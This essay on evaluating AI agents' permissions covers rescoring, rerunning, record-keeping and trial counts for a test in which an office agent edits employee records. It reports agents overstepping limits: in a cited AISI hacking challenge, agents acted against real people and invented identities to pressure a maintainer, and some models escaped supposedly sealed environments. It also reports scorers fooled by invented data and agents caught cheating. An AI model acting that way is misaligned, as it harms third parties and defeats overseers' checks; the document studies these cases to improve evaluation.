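To rescore a test, a second person applies the scoring rules to the saved trials again, or applies different rules, without running the agent. Rescoring can catch a faulty scorer or a questionable exclusion with little effort. It requires the full log of each trial, the state of the environment before and after it, the scorer's code, and a list of the trials the first operator left out. For example, if the office tester kept only the final version of Anna Lind's record, nobody can check later whether the agent also changed the other 399 records.

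To rerun a test, a second operator needs the whole package (the tasks, scaffold, tools, starting data and scorer) and access to the same model. A rerun shows whether the first result was luck and whether it depended on something outside the package, such as a library on the first operator's machine. The rerun will repeat any errors inside the package, such as the misnamed file in Intercode.

To rebuild a test, the second operator writes new tasks, tools and scoring code from a written description. The description has to specify many small details, such as whether the office agent may ask the manager for a postcode. Rebuilding can expose a fault in the original code, because a second programmer probably won't make the same mistake. However, a different result is hard to interpret, since the two versions may differ in hundreds of ways. The operator can then rerun the original package. If that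 gives the original result, differences between the two versions probably caused the discrepancy. If it doesn't, the operator should first suspect chance, the machines or the company serving the model.

It makes sense to rescore first. Rescoring needs no new trials, and there is little point in rerunning a test whose scorer doesn't work.

### A scorer that accepted invented data

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found a serious fault in the scorer of their own benchmark, ComtradeBench (*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, 2026). In this benchmark, the agent downloads trade records page by page from a simulated service, retries when the service fails, and removes duplicates and summary rows. It then submits the cleaned records with a log of its work and a short report that includes the number of records.

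The original scorer gave points for six qualities, including correctness, but never compared the submitted records with the correct ones. To judge correctness, it checked whether the number of records matched the number in the agent's own report. In tests with prepared submissions, correct records scored 0.987 out of 1, and so did invented records with a consistent report. An empty file with a tidy report and log scored 0.648. Correct records lost 0.398 if the report contradicted them.

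The researchers replaced this scorer with F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of submitted records that are right and R is the share of the right records that the agent submitted. The invented set scores 0 on F1 and the correct set scores 1. The original scores had confirmed the team's preregistered prediction about a stress test, but the effect disappeared when they rescored the same trials with F1.

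Rescoring couldn't repair the benchmark's leaderboard, though, because the scaffold left the model almost nothing to decide. It retried failed calls, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 points out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers ran seven models in this scaffold, all seven submitted identical data, so each scorer gave all seven the same score. Differences appeared only when the researchers also left those decisions to the model, which required new trials. Eight models then ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0 for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. A zero doesn't necessarily mean that a model handled the faults badly, because in the new setup it also had to write out all the cleaned records itself, and a weak model could fail at that.

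The same team checked τ-bench and found that its scorer does measure outcomes. But switching among τ-bench's four scaffolds shifted one model's score by as much as 0.267 and changed how the models ranked.

A permission test would have the same fault as ComtradeBench if its scorer relied on the agent's own report of its changes. An agent that overwrote the accountant's address and reported one successful edit would pass. An operator can check for this in a few minutes by giving the scorer four prepared databases: one with the correct edit, one with no edit, one with the wrong Anna Lind changed, and one with all 400 addresses changed. The scorer should count only the first as a success and only the last two as harm. The record should include the results of this check alongside the scorer's version.

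### What current guidance asks for

The US standards agency, NIST, released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2, in January 2026. It covers language models and agents, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments until 31 March. The draft doesn't appear to have been finalized. Guidance published in July by NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes, still linked to the January version. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on a separate draft, SP 2400-801, which uses a new numbering style.

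According to the comment by the Princeton University researchers, the draft of AI 800-2 lists the number of trials per item as a setting and frames the choice mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It distinguishes uncertainty due to the model's random choices from uncertainty due to the selection of test items. The comment also reports that the draft suggests giving results for individual items as well as averages, calls releasing transcripts an emerging practice, and warns that a statistical analysis may not account for the prompt's format or the conditions in the environment. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) adds that the draft treats the scaffold as a setting of the test and covers budgets for tokens, time and money.

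The Princeton University researchers would require repeated trials, and they run each task five times themselves. They also want testers to report how much each task's outcome varies between runs, how severe the failures are, and how the score changes when the tester rewords instructions, reorders data fields or makes a tool fail. They consider transcripts essential for judging safety. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common failure for every model, which was visible in the transcripts but not in the final scores.

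The record should state whether a confidence interval describes accuracy on the benchmark's fixed items or on the wider population of items they represent, a distinction made in NIST's report AI 800-3. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian government department for innovation and industry, recommends the interval for the wider population in almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval from 74% to 89%. A firm that tests every task its agent does needs only the interval for the fixed items.

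NAAIMES has the most concrete list of what to keep. The list includes full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and interactions with the environment, separate logs from any language model that acts as a judge, the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code, the prompts, and the settings for generating and scoring answers. Operators should also label each run as debugging, development or final, so that an outsider can see how many attempts came before the published one. But the list is for tests of models and leaves out much of what a permission test depends on, including tool descriptions, the order of the tools, the agent's permissions and the approval of its actions.

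Zhang, Xu and colleagues want every agent score to come with a description of the scaffold, including how it builds the context, handles tool calls and checks outputs. They cite a case in which adding one helper agent for code search raised scores on SWE-bench Pro by 2.1 to 2.2 points, enough to reverse the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The figures come from a leaderboard run by Morph, which makes the search tool, so it would be good to have them independently repeated. Even so, anyone comparing the two models would want to know which one had the extra tool.

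The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Zhu et al., 2025) is mainly for people who build benchmarks. It covers specifying tool versions, clearing leftover data between trials, keeping the answers out of the agent's reach, reporting statistical uncertainty and checking the scoring. Its examples of scoring problems include τ-bench tasks on which an empty response counted as a success. A builder can do all of this without knowing who will approve the agent's calls, because that depends on whoever runs the benchmark later.

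HAL, Princeton's agent leaderboard, follows some of this advice. Its shared software, which it calls a harness, launches the agents, tracks their costs and saves their logs. The harness doesn't replace the agents' own scaffolds, so two HAL scores for the same model can still come from different scaffolds. HAL also rarely repeats a trial with the same model, scaffold and task, which limited what Hardy and colleagues could learn from its data.

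### A record for a permission test

The table lists what the operator of the office test should record. For each entry, the last column gives an example of a difference between two operators that recording it would reveal.

| Field | What to record | A difference it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and provider | Exact version, the company serving it, and the dates of the trials | One provider accepts less context, so the second Anna Lind drops out |
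| Numerical precision | Digits or bits used to store the model's weights, and the serving software | A compressed copy of the model makes more malformed calls |
| Scaffold commit | The identifier of the exact code version, with all instructions and the step limit | One version retries failed calls itself, so the model never sees the error |
| Tool descriptions and hashes | The full text and input schema of each tool, and a hash of both | One record editor accepts a list of employees and the other accepts only one |
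| Tool order | The order in which the model saw the tools in each trial | The database tool comes first for one operator and last for the other |
| Permission policy | What each credential allows, and what other software the agent can reach | One operator hides the database tool but leaves a command line that can do the same job |
| Approval rule | Who or what approves each kind of call, and what happens if nobody answers | Unattended database commands run in one host and fail in the other |
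| Machine limits | Memory, processor time and time limits | The single-record editor times out on the slower machine, and the agent turns to the database tool |
| Seeds | Starting numbers for the tool order, simulated faults and, where possible, the model's random choices | The editor fails on different tasks for each operator |
| Number of trials | Trials per task, and all runs, including abandoned ones | One operator publishes the average of three runs and the other publishes the best |
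| Exclusions | Every trial left out or rerun, with the reason | The same 50 trials give 80% with server crashes counted and 87% without |
| Scorer version | Code, answer key, and the model and instructions of any judge | One scorer checks one employee record and the other checks all 400 |
| Full logs | Every message, call and response, and the database before and after | An agent bypasses the postcode check and still gets the right final address |

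The operator should save the text of each tool description and its hash. Comparing hashes quickly shows whether two descriptions differ, but the text is needed to see how. The hash should cover the description as the model received it, because a host may shorten the supplier's version. Two operators also have to agree on a format before they compare hashes, because even an extra space changes the hash.

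A seed isn't always enough to recreate a trial, because the same seed may produce a different tool order in another version of the software. The operator should save the order as well. The office agent's three tools have 6 possible orders, and the six tools in a ToolPrivBench scenario have 720. But in ComtradeBench, the task and the seed determine all the data, so anyone who knows both can recreate the duplicates, the faults and the correct answers.

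Some entries may be impossible to fill in. For example, a provider may not reveal the precision at which it runs a model. The operator should then write "unknown", because an empty field could also mean that nobody checked.

Logs take up the most storage, but researchers can use them to answer questions the operator hadn't thought of when the test began. Successful cheating, for example, looks like ordinary success in a table of final scores but can be found in the logs. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* reports that CAISI, a NIST centre, used AI tools to search its own transcripts, and found and fixed cases in which agents had cheated.

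With two complete records, the operators can list the fields in which their tests differ. If five fields differ, changing them one at a time takes five extra runs, while testing every combination takes 32 runs in all. Changing one field at a time can miss settings that affect the result only in combination. For example, a tight memory limit might do no harm unless the scaffold also stops after the first crash.

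### Frozen and live environments

A rerun is easiest in a frozen environment, where the tester saves a copy of all systems and data and starts every trial from it. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that the NIST draft describes benchmarks as better suited to stable tasks than to changing ones. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist also favours an environment that stays the same.

Supporters of live testing can reply that a deployed agent must cope with change. Freezing can also make a correct answer look wrong. ISED notes that the correct answer to "Who is Canada's current prime minister?" changes over time. If an agent looks up the new prime minister after an election, an old answer key will mark it wrong.

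If a tester saves every response the agent received from a live website, others can use the recording to rescore the trials, but they can't rerun the agent on it. The recording contains only the responses to the calls the first agent made. Bjarnason and colleagues found that identical runs usually diverge within the first 1% of the transcript, so a new run will soon make a call that has no recorded response.

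The case for freezing is stronger for a permission test, because the office agent must face the same records with and without its database tool. Otherwise, the tester can't tell whether the tool caused a change in harm. Once the agent has overwritten 400 live addresses, the next trial can't start from the same point unless somebody restores them. The tester can still study the effects of change by deliberately altering the frozen copy, as the Princeton University researchers recommend. For example, the tester could rename a data field or make the editor fail, and others could repeat the test with and without that alteration. This covers only the changes the tester thinks of, so a firm still needs a small, closely supervised trial on live requests before it relies on the result.

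Once a provider withdraws a model that it never released for download, outsiders can't rerun any test that used it, even if the environment has been preserved. They can only rescore the logs or repeat the test with a different model. An operator who expects to repeat a test for years could include an openly released model and keep a copy of its weights and serving software.

Operators who rent their models can test the old and new versions side by side while both are available. If they do this at every replacement, they can add up the differences to compare models that were never available at the same time. Error accumulates, so if each comparison has an independent standard error of 2 points, the total over four replacements has a standard error of 4 points (2 × √4). The method assumes that the difference between two models stays the same when the environment changes, which may be false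 if one model suits the new environment better.

### Logs that outsiders can't see

Some logs are too dangerous to publish. A permission test with planted attacks, for example, produces a list of the instructions that worked. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developers who have to fix the problem. When the test data must stay secret, the operator can publish how they created and checked it, perhaps with invented examples.

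Publishing test questions also lets developers train on them, deliberately or not. ISED thinks that only withholding a large proportion of a test set will reduce this risk substantially, because developers can use the released questions to generate similar ones. HAL encrypts the logs it publishes, which keeps them out of automatically collected training data. Researchers can still decrypt the logs, but so can a developer who wants to train on them.

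The office logs also contain employees' names and home addresses, which the firm may have no right to share, even with a trusted researcher. But replacing the names can hide the cause of an error. If two employees are named Anna Lind and the firm's software renames one Maria Berg and the other Eva Holm, a reader can no longer see why the agent confused them. Both need the same new name, and the postcode missing from the original addresses must also be missing from the replacements.

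A safer plan is to run the main test on an invented database with the same difficulties, including shared names and incomplete addresses, and publish those logs in full. The firm can keep the logs from real requests on its own machines and let an outside auditor rescore them there. It can also publish a hash of the private logs on the day of the test. If an auditor later computes the same hash, the logs haven't changed since then, although the firm could still have left out some trials before computing the original hash.

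## How many trials, environments and operators a permission test needs

The right size for a test depends on what the tester wants to claim. After removing the office agent's database tool, a tester might claim that task success falls by no more than 5 percentage points, that a certain harm is rare, that the effect of the removal holds across offices, or that it will hold in one particular office. Five hundred trials can be enough for one of these claims and far too few for another.

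### Success falls by no more than 5 points

Suppose the agent completes 40 of 50 tasks with the database tool and 40 of 50 without it. No significance test will find a difference, because the two scores are the same. But if the tasks are a sample of the firm's work and each trial is independent, the difference has a standard error of 8 points, so the test is too small to rule out a true loss of 13 points (1.645 × 8).

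People often mistake a test's failure to find a difference for proof that nothing changed. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test had failed to find a difference.

A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that success falls by at least a margin δ, and requires the data to reject it. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends this test when the new version has an advantage that the score doesn't capture. Here, the advantage is the agent's reduced authority.

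Let p₁ be the true success rate with the tool and p₂ the rate without it. With n independent trials in each arm (with the tool and without it), the difference between the measured rates has the standard error

SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

At the one-sided 5% level, the tester can claim non-inferiority if the measured difference, minus 1.645 standard errors, is still above −δ. An 80% chance of passing adds 0.842 standard errors, as in the earlier calculation for comparing two agents, so the true loss, p₁ − p₂, must be at least 2.487 standard errors below the margin. This gives

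n ≥ 2.487² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (δ − (p₁ − p₂))²

If the agent succeeds in 80% of trials in both arms and the margin is 5 points, the test needs about 790 independent trials per arm (6.185 × 0.32 / 0.0025). A margin of 2 points would require about 4,950 per arm.

The calculation assumes that removing the tool causes no loss, which *Superiority and non-inferiority* describes as the convention in medical trials. If the true loss is 2 points, which the firm would accept, the tester needs about 2,280 trials per arm for the same chance of showing that the loss is below 5 points. *Through the looking glass* requires the whole of a two-sided 95% interval to lie above −δ, which amounts to a one-sided 2.5% test and raises the 790 trials per arm to about 1,000.

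Running each task both with and without the tool reduces the number of trials needed. The difference within each pair is −1, 0 or 1. If the average difference is zero, the variance of the differences equals the share of pairs in which the two trials disagree. If they disagree in 22% of pairs, the tester needs 6.185 × 0.22 / 0.0025, or about 545 pairs.

Pairing made a similar difference when Parkinson and colleagues tested privilege labels. On Qwen3-8B, the labels lowered task completion by 5.1 points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 8.5. That interval implies a variance of about 0.16 per pair, compared with 0.38 for two separate sets of tasks. The labels almost certainly reduced completion on this model, but 544 pairs are too few to tell whether the loss was more or less than 5 points.

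These totals assume a different task for each trial or pair. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of agents whose tool use must follow set policies, had 90 paired runs but 15 tasks, so its analysis uses 15 independent units. Four of the six versions tested failed a non-inferiority test with a 10-point margin only because their intervals were wider than the margin. Two versions of the same configuration moved the score by 13.3 points in opposite directions.

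A firm that tests every kind of job its agent does needs far fewer trials, because differences between tasks add no error. With an intraclass correlation of 0.6, 40% of the variance in each arm, or 0.064, comes from chance differences between runs of the same task. The variances of the two arms add up to 0.128, so the firm needs about 317 trials in each arm, which takes seven full runs of its 50 tasks.

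Scoring individual actions as well as whole tasks can also help. In *ETA* (2026), a study of changes to an agent's working loop, the agent completed only 26 to 30 of 155 tasks with each version. The analysis therefore counts how many of 692 actions were correct, and resamples whole tasks because actions within a task can succeed or fail together. The office tester could likewise score whether the agent found the right record, entered the right street and left the other fields alone. But an agent can get most steps right and still leave the task unfinished, so this score doesn't measure how often it completes tasks.

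### Choosing the margin

No statistical rule sets the margin at 5 points. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found 58 trials that set their margin as a difference between two percentages. The median margin was 8 points, the middle half were between 3 and 10, and the full range was 0.5 to 37. *Superiority and non-inferiority* argues that the margin should be the smallest difference that matters in practice. For the office, that difference depends on how long a clerk takes to finish a failed request.

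*ETA* instead sets the margin to the largest difference found between versions that should have behaved identically. The researchers fixed the margin before they looked at the effect of interest, so they could not adjust it to suit the result. But a noisier test gets a wider margin, and passing shows only that the loss is no larger than the test's usual noise. A firm could find a loss of that size unacceptable.

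Choosing the margin after seeing the data is worse. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) compares compressed copies of coding models on 542 tasks and discloses that its 3-point margin was chosen this way. After correction for multiple comparisons, two results have a p-value of 0.051, so a slightly wider margin would have turned both into successes.

The average loss can also stay within the margin while every request in one group fails. If 4% of requests lack a postcode and all of them fail without the database tool, the average loss is only 4 points. A tester who already suspects such a group should set a separate margin for it and include enough of those requests to test it.

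### Showing that a harm is rare

If an agent does no harm in n independent trials, the true harm rate could still be above zero. Suppose it is p. The chance of seeing no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. With 300 clean trials, the harm rate is probably below 1%.

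The rule assumes that trials are independent. Running 50 office tasks six times each gives 300 trials, but with an intraclass correlation of 0.6 they provide only as much information as about 75 independent trials, which raises the limit to 4%. A tester who has seen no harm can't estimate that correlation for harm, so it is safer to count each task once, which gives a limit of about 6% for 50 tasks without harm.

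Even different tasks can partly repeat one another. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of side effects in tool-using agents, builds 201 tasks from 47 templates and treats the templates as the independent units. If a particular harm never occurred in such a test, the upper limit on its rate would be 6.2% with 47 units, compared with 1.5% if every task counted as independent.

A tester should also expect some harmful trials, since an agent with a true harm rate of 0.5% gets through 300 trials without harm only 22% of the time. After one harmful trial, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, so keeping it at 1% takes 474 trials, or about 630 after two. The tester should decide in advance whether to extend the test after a harmful trial, because stopping as soon as the result looks good makes the limit too low.

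Showing that removing the tool reduces a rare harm is even harder. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% with 80% power in a two-sided 5% test takes about 2,300 independent trials in each arm. It may be better to focus on the requests most likely to lead to harm. If only requests without a postcode carry any risk, and they make up a tenth of all requests, 300 trials on them with no harm put an upper bound of 1% on their harm rate and 0.1% on the overall rate. The overall bound doesn't hold if other requests are risky too.

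The definition of harm matters as much as the number of trials. GPT-5.2 had no early escalation in Parkinson and colleagues' 544 scenarios when it was given both the labels and the least-privilege instruction. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the early escalation rate at about 0.6% for scenarios of this kind. But the model used a powerful tool in 2.4% of the scenarios after trying all the standard ones, so a firm that considers any such use harmful can't claim a harm rate below 1%.

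### Ten runs in 122

*Incident Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2026, shows how much a harm rate can depend on the test's setup. AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, giving them open internet access and switching off some safety filters. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The worst case involved an open-source project. An agent tried to get harmful code added to it and invented identities to put pressure on the maintainer, who refused.

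The overall rate is 8.2%. The Wilson interval, which works better than the usual formula for small samples and extreme rates, is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the measured rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It gives 4.5 to 14.4%. But AISI attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The split by model therefore follows by subtraction.

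| Model | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 11.4 to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.5 to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0 to 8.0% |
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.5 to 14.4% |

The overall rate of 8.2% is not representative of any of these seven models. If each had made the same number of runs, the same individual rates would have given an overall rate of 3.4%.

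All the intervals are probably too narrow, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted scope, although AISI saw the behaviour in correctly configured runs too. The zero for the other five models is weak evidence that they are safe. In October 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that simulated versions of the test produced similar problems in models from several companies, most prominently in Mythos 5.

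A much larger test produced a much lower rate. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs and found three in which a model had broken into a real organisation, or about 2 in 100,000. But those environments were supposed to be sealed, and the models got out only because of a configuration error, so most of the runs probably offered no such opportunity. A firm can't use either rate to estimate how often its own agent will do damage. It has to measure how often harm occurs in trials where the agent has the access it will have at work.

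### The effect holds across settings

A claim about offices in general needs a sample of offices. In a crossed design, every operator tests the agent in every environment. If E environments and O operators produce N pairs of trials in total, the average effect of removing the tool has the standard error

SE² = σ_E²/E + σ_O²/O + σ_t²/N

Here σ_E and σ_O are the standard deviations of the true effect between environments and between operators, and σ_t² is the variance of a single pair. Each term shrinks only as its own denominator grows, so the reliability of a test with few scaffolds has a ceiling.

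Nobody seems to have measured σ_E or σ_O for a permission test, so these figures are assumptions: σ_E is 6 points between environments, σ_O is 3 points between operators, and the variance for a pair is 0.22. Every operator runs 100 paired tasks in each environment.

| Environments | Operators | Runs in each combination | Total pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 500 | 7.0 points |
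| 1 | 1 | 50 | 5,000 | 6.7 points |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 3,000 | 4.0 points |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 1,800 | 3.2 points |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | 9,000 | 3.0 points |
| 16 | 6 | 1 | 9,600 | 2.0 points |

In the first row, the three terms are 36, 9 and 4.4 square points. Increasing the number of runs tenfold, to 50, cuts the third term to 0.44 but doesn't change the other two, so the 4,500 extra pairs reduce the standard error by only 0.3 points. Using six environments and three operators with a single run each gives a much smaller standard error, with about a third as many pairs as the 50 runs.

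Even with a standard error of 3.0, a test can show that the average loss is below 5 points only if the measured loss is almost exactly zero (1.645 × 3.04 = 5.0). To have an 80% chance of showing this when the true average loss is zero, the test needs a standard error of about 2.0, as in the last row. The real requirement is stricter because the tester has to estimate the variances, and three operators give a very poor estimate of the variance between operators. Resampling the data doesn't solve this. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) warns that resampling whole projects "is not a cure for very few clusters".

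The formula also leaves out several interactions. Removing the tool may hurt performance more than usual when a particular operator works in a particular environment. If this interaction has a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error rises from 3.0 to 3.2 in the six-by-three design and from 7.0 to 8.1 in the first row. The effect on a task may also depend on the environment or the operator.

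Tasks cause a larger error if the 100 are only a sample, because every run repeats the same tasks. Suppose 0.09 of the 0.22 comes from lasting differences between tasks, such as whether the request includes a postcode. Only using more tasks reduces that part of the error. In the six-by-three design with five runs, it raises the standard error from 3.0 to 4.3.

A full crossed design may also be impractical, since few firms will let outside operators test on their databases. Instead, each of three operators could test two environments of their own. With five runs, this takes 3,000 pairs and has a standard error of 3.1 points, almost as low as that of the crossed design, which takes 9,000 pairs. But when two results differ, it is harder to tell whether the operator or the environment was responsible.

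A tester who can't vary everything should start with what is likely to change the effect most. Parkinson and colleagues found that, averaged over eight models, the labels lowered early escalation by 9 to 13 points in every field, from coding to education. The reduction varied more between models, from 0.4 to 19.3 points. Averaging over models hides some of the variation between fields, but someone testing such labels would probably learn more from adding a second model than a second field.

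### The effect will hold at one new site

A firm reading the published result cares about its own office more than the average. Suppose k sites, each with its own environment and operator, measured an average effect Δ̄, and their results have a standard deviation of s. The confidence interval for the average effect across all such sites is

Δ̄ ± t × s/√k

The prediction interval for one new site is

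Δ̄ ± t × s√(1 + 1/k)

where t comes from Student's t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The 1 under the square root is there because the new site will differ from the average, however well the testers know the average.

If the standard deviations are again 6 points for environments and 3 for operators, the standard deviation across sites is √(36 + 9), or 6.7 points. The 95% intervals below leave out chance variation in the trials.

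| Sites tested | Margin on the average effect | Margin on the effect at a new site |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±16.7 points | ±33.3 points |
| 6 | ±7.0 points | ±18.6 points |
| 10 | ±4.8 points | ±15.9 points |
| 30 | ±2.5 points | ±13.9 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±13.1 points |

Even if testing at unlimited sites showed that offices lose exactly 1 point on average without the tool, a new office would still have about a 28% chance of losing more than 5 points.

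The published results on labels show how much one model can change such predictions. Across the eight models that Parkinson and colleagues tested, the labels changed task completion by between −36.8 and +10.3 points. If the models were a random sample, the prediction interval for a ninth would run from −39 to +30 points. Leaving out Llama, the model with the largest fall, narrows it to between −14 and +13. The calculation assumes a normal distribution, which is doubtful given one extreme result out of eight. A firm also cannot know in advance whether its model will behave like Llama.

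A small local test can be more informative than all of this outside evidence. After six outside sites, the prediction for the new office has a standard error of 7.2 points (6.7 × √(7/6)), even if s is known exactly and however many trials each site ran. If the firm runs all 50 of its own kinds of task once with the tool and once without it, for a total of 100 trials, the standard error is √(0.128/50), or 5.1 points.

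The firm can also combine the local and outside results, weighting each by the inverse of its variance, which gives a standard error of 4.1 points. After seven local runs, the outside results hardly improve the estimate. They are most useful before the local test, when they help the firm decide whether the change is worth trying, and for rare harms, which a local test is too small to find.

### Minimum numbers and a small budget

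The table lists the minimum for each claim. The figures derived from the formulas depend on the assumed success rates and variances.

| Claim | What limits it | Defensible minimum | Derived or conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success falls by no more than 5 points in one setup | Number of different tasks | 790 trials in each arm, or 545 pairs | Numbers derived. The margin, the 5% error rate and the 80% power are conventions |
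| A harm occurs in less than 1% of trials | Number of different tasks in which it could occur | 300 with no harm, or 474 with one | Numbers derived. The 95% confidence is a convention, and the firm chooses the 1% |
| The average effect holds across settings | Environments and operators | 6 environments and 3 operators for a rough average; 6 operators to estimate how much they differ | Standard error of 3 points derived from assumed variances. Six operators follows ASTM's minimum for laboratories |
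| The effect holds at one new site | How much that site differs from the average | 7 local runs of all 50 tasks in each arm | Derived, with the same conventions as the first claim |

Costs also affect the best design. Suppose setting up an environment costs c_E and each pair of trials costs c_t. For a fixed budget, the standard error of the average across environments is smallest when the number of pairs in each environment is

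m = √((c_E/c_t) × (σ_t²/σ_E²))

If setting up an environment costs as much as running 500 pairs, the assumed variances of 0.22 for a pair and 0.0036 between environments (a standard deviation of 6 points) give m = 175. A budget worth 4,050 pairs then pays for six environments with 175 pairs each. Ignoring variation between operators, the standard error is 2.8 points, compared with 6.1 points if the whole budget is spent in one environment. Rebalancing can also save money on existing benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the trials evenly would match the reliability of the $47,000 HAL evaluation for about $19,000.

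A tester with about 2,000 trials to spend could proceed in stages:

1. Run the 50 office tasks twice with the database tool and twice without it (200 trials). If success falls by more than 11 points, stop, because the true loss on those tasks is then very probably above 5.
2. Run the tasks once with and once without the tool in five more environments (500 trials). If the losses differ widely, give up the general claim and look for the cause.
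3. Have two outside operators each repeat the test in two of those environments (400 trials). This can expose a large operator effect but can't measure a small one.
4. Run 300 new tasks once each without the tool, and check the whole database for harm after every trial. The tasks should differ in more than the employee's name.
5. Add five runs with and five without the tool in the environment where the agent will work (500 trials), which brings that environment to seven runs in each arm.

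The plan uses 1,900 trials. A firm deciding only for itself can skip the second and third stages and run only 1,000. In either case, the tester should use early results only to stop a failing test. A tester who checks after every stage and claims success as soon as the results look good will approve a harmful cut more than 5% of the time. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* recommends fixing the main outcome and the budget in advance, or correcting for repeated checks.
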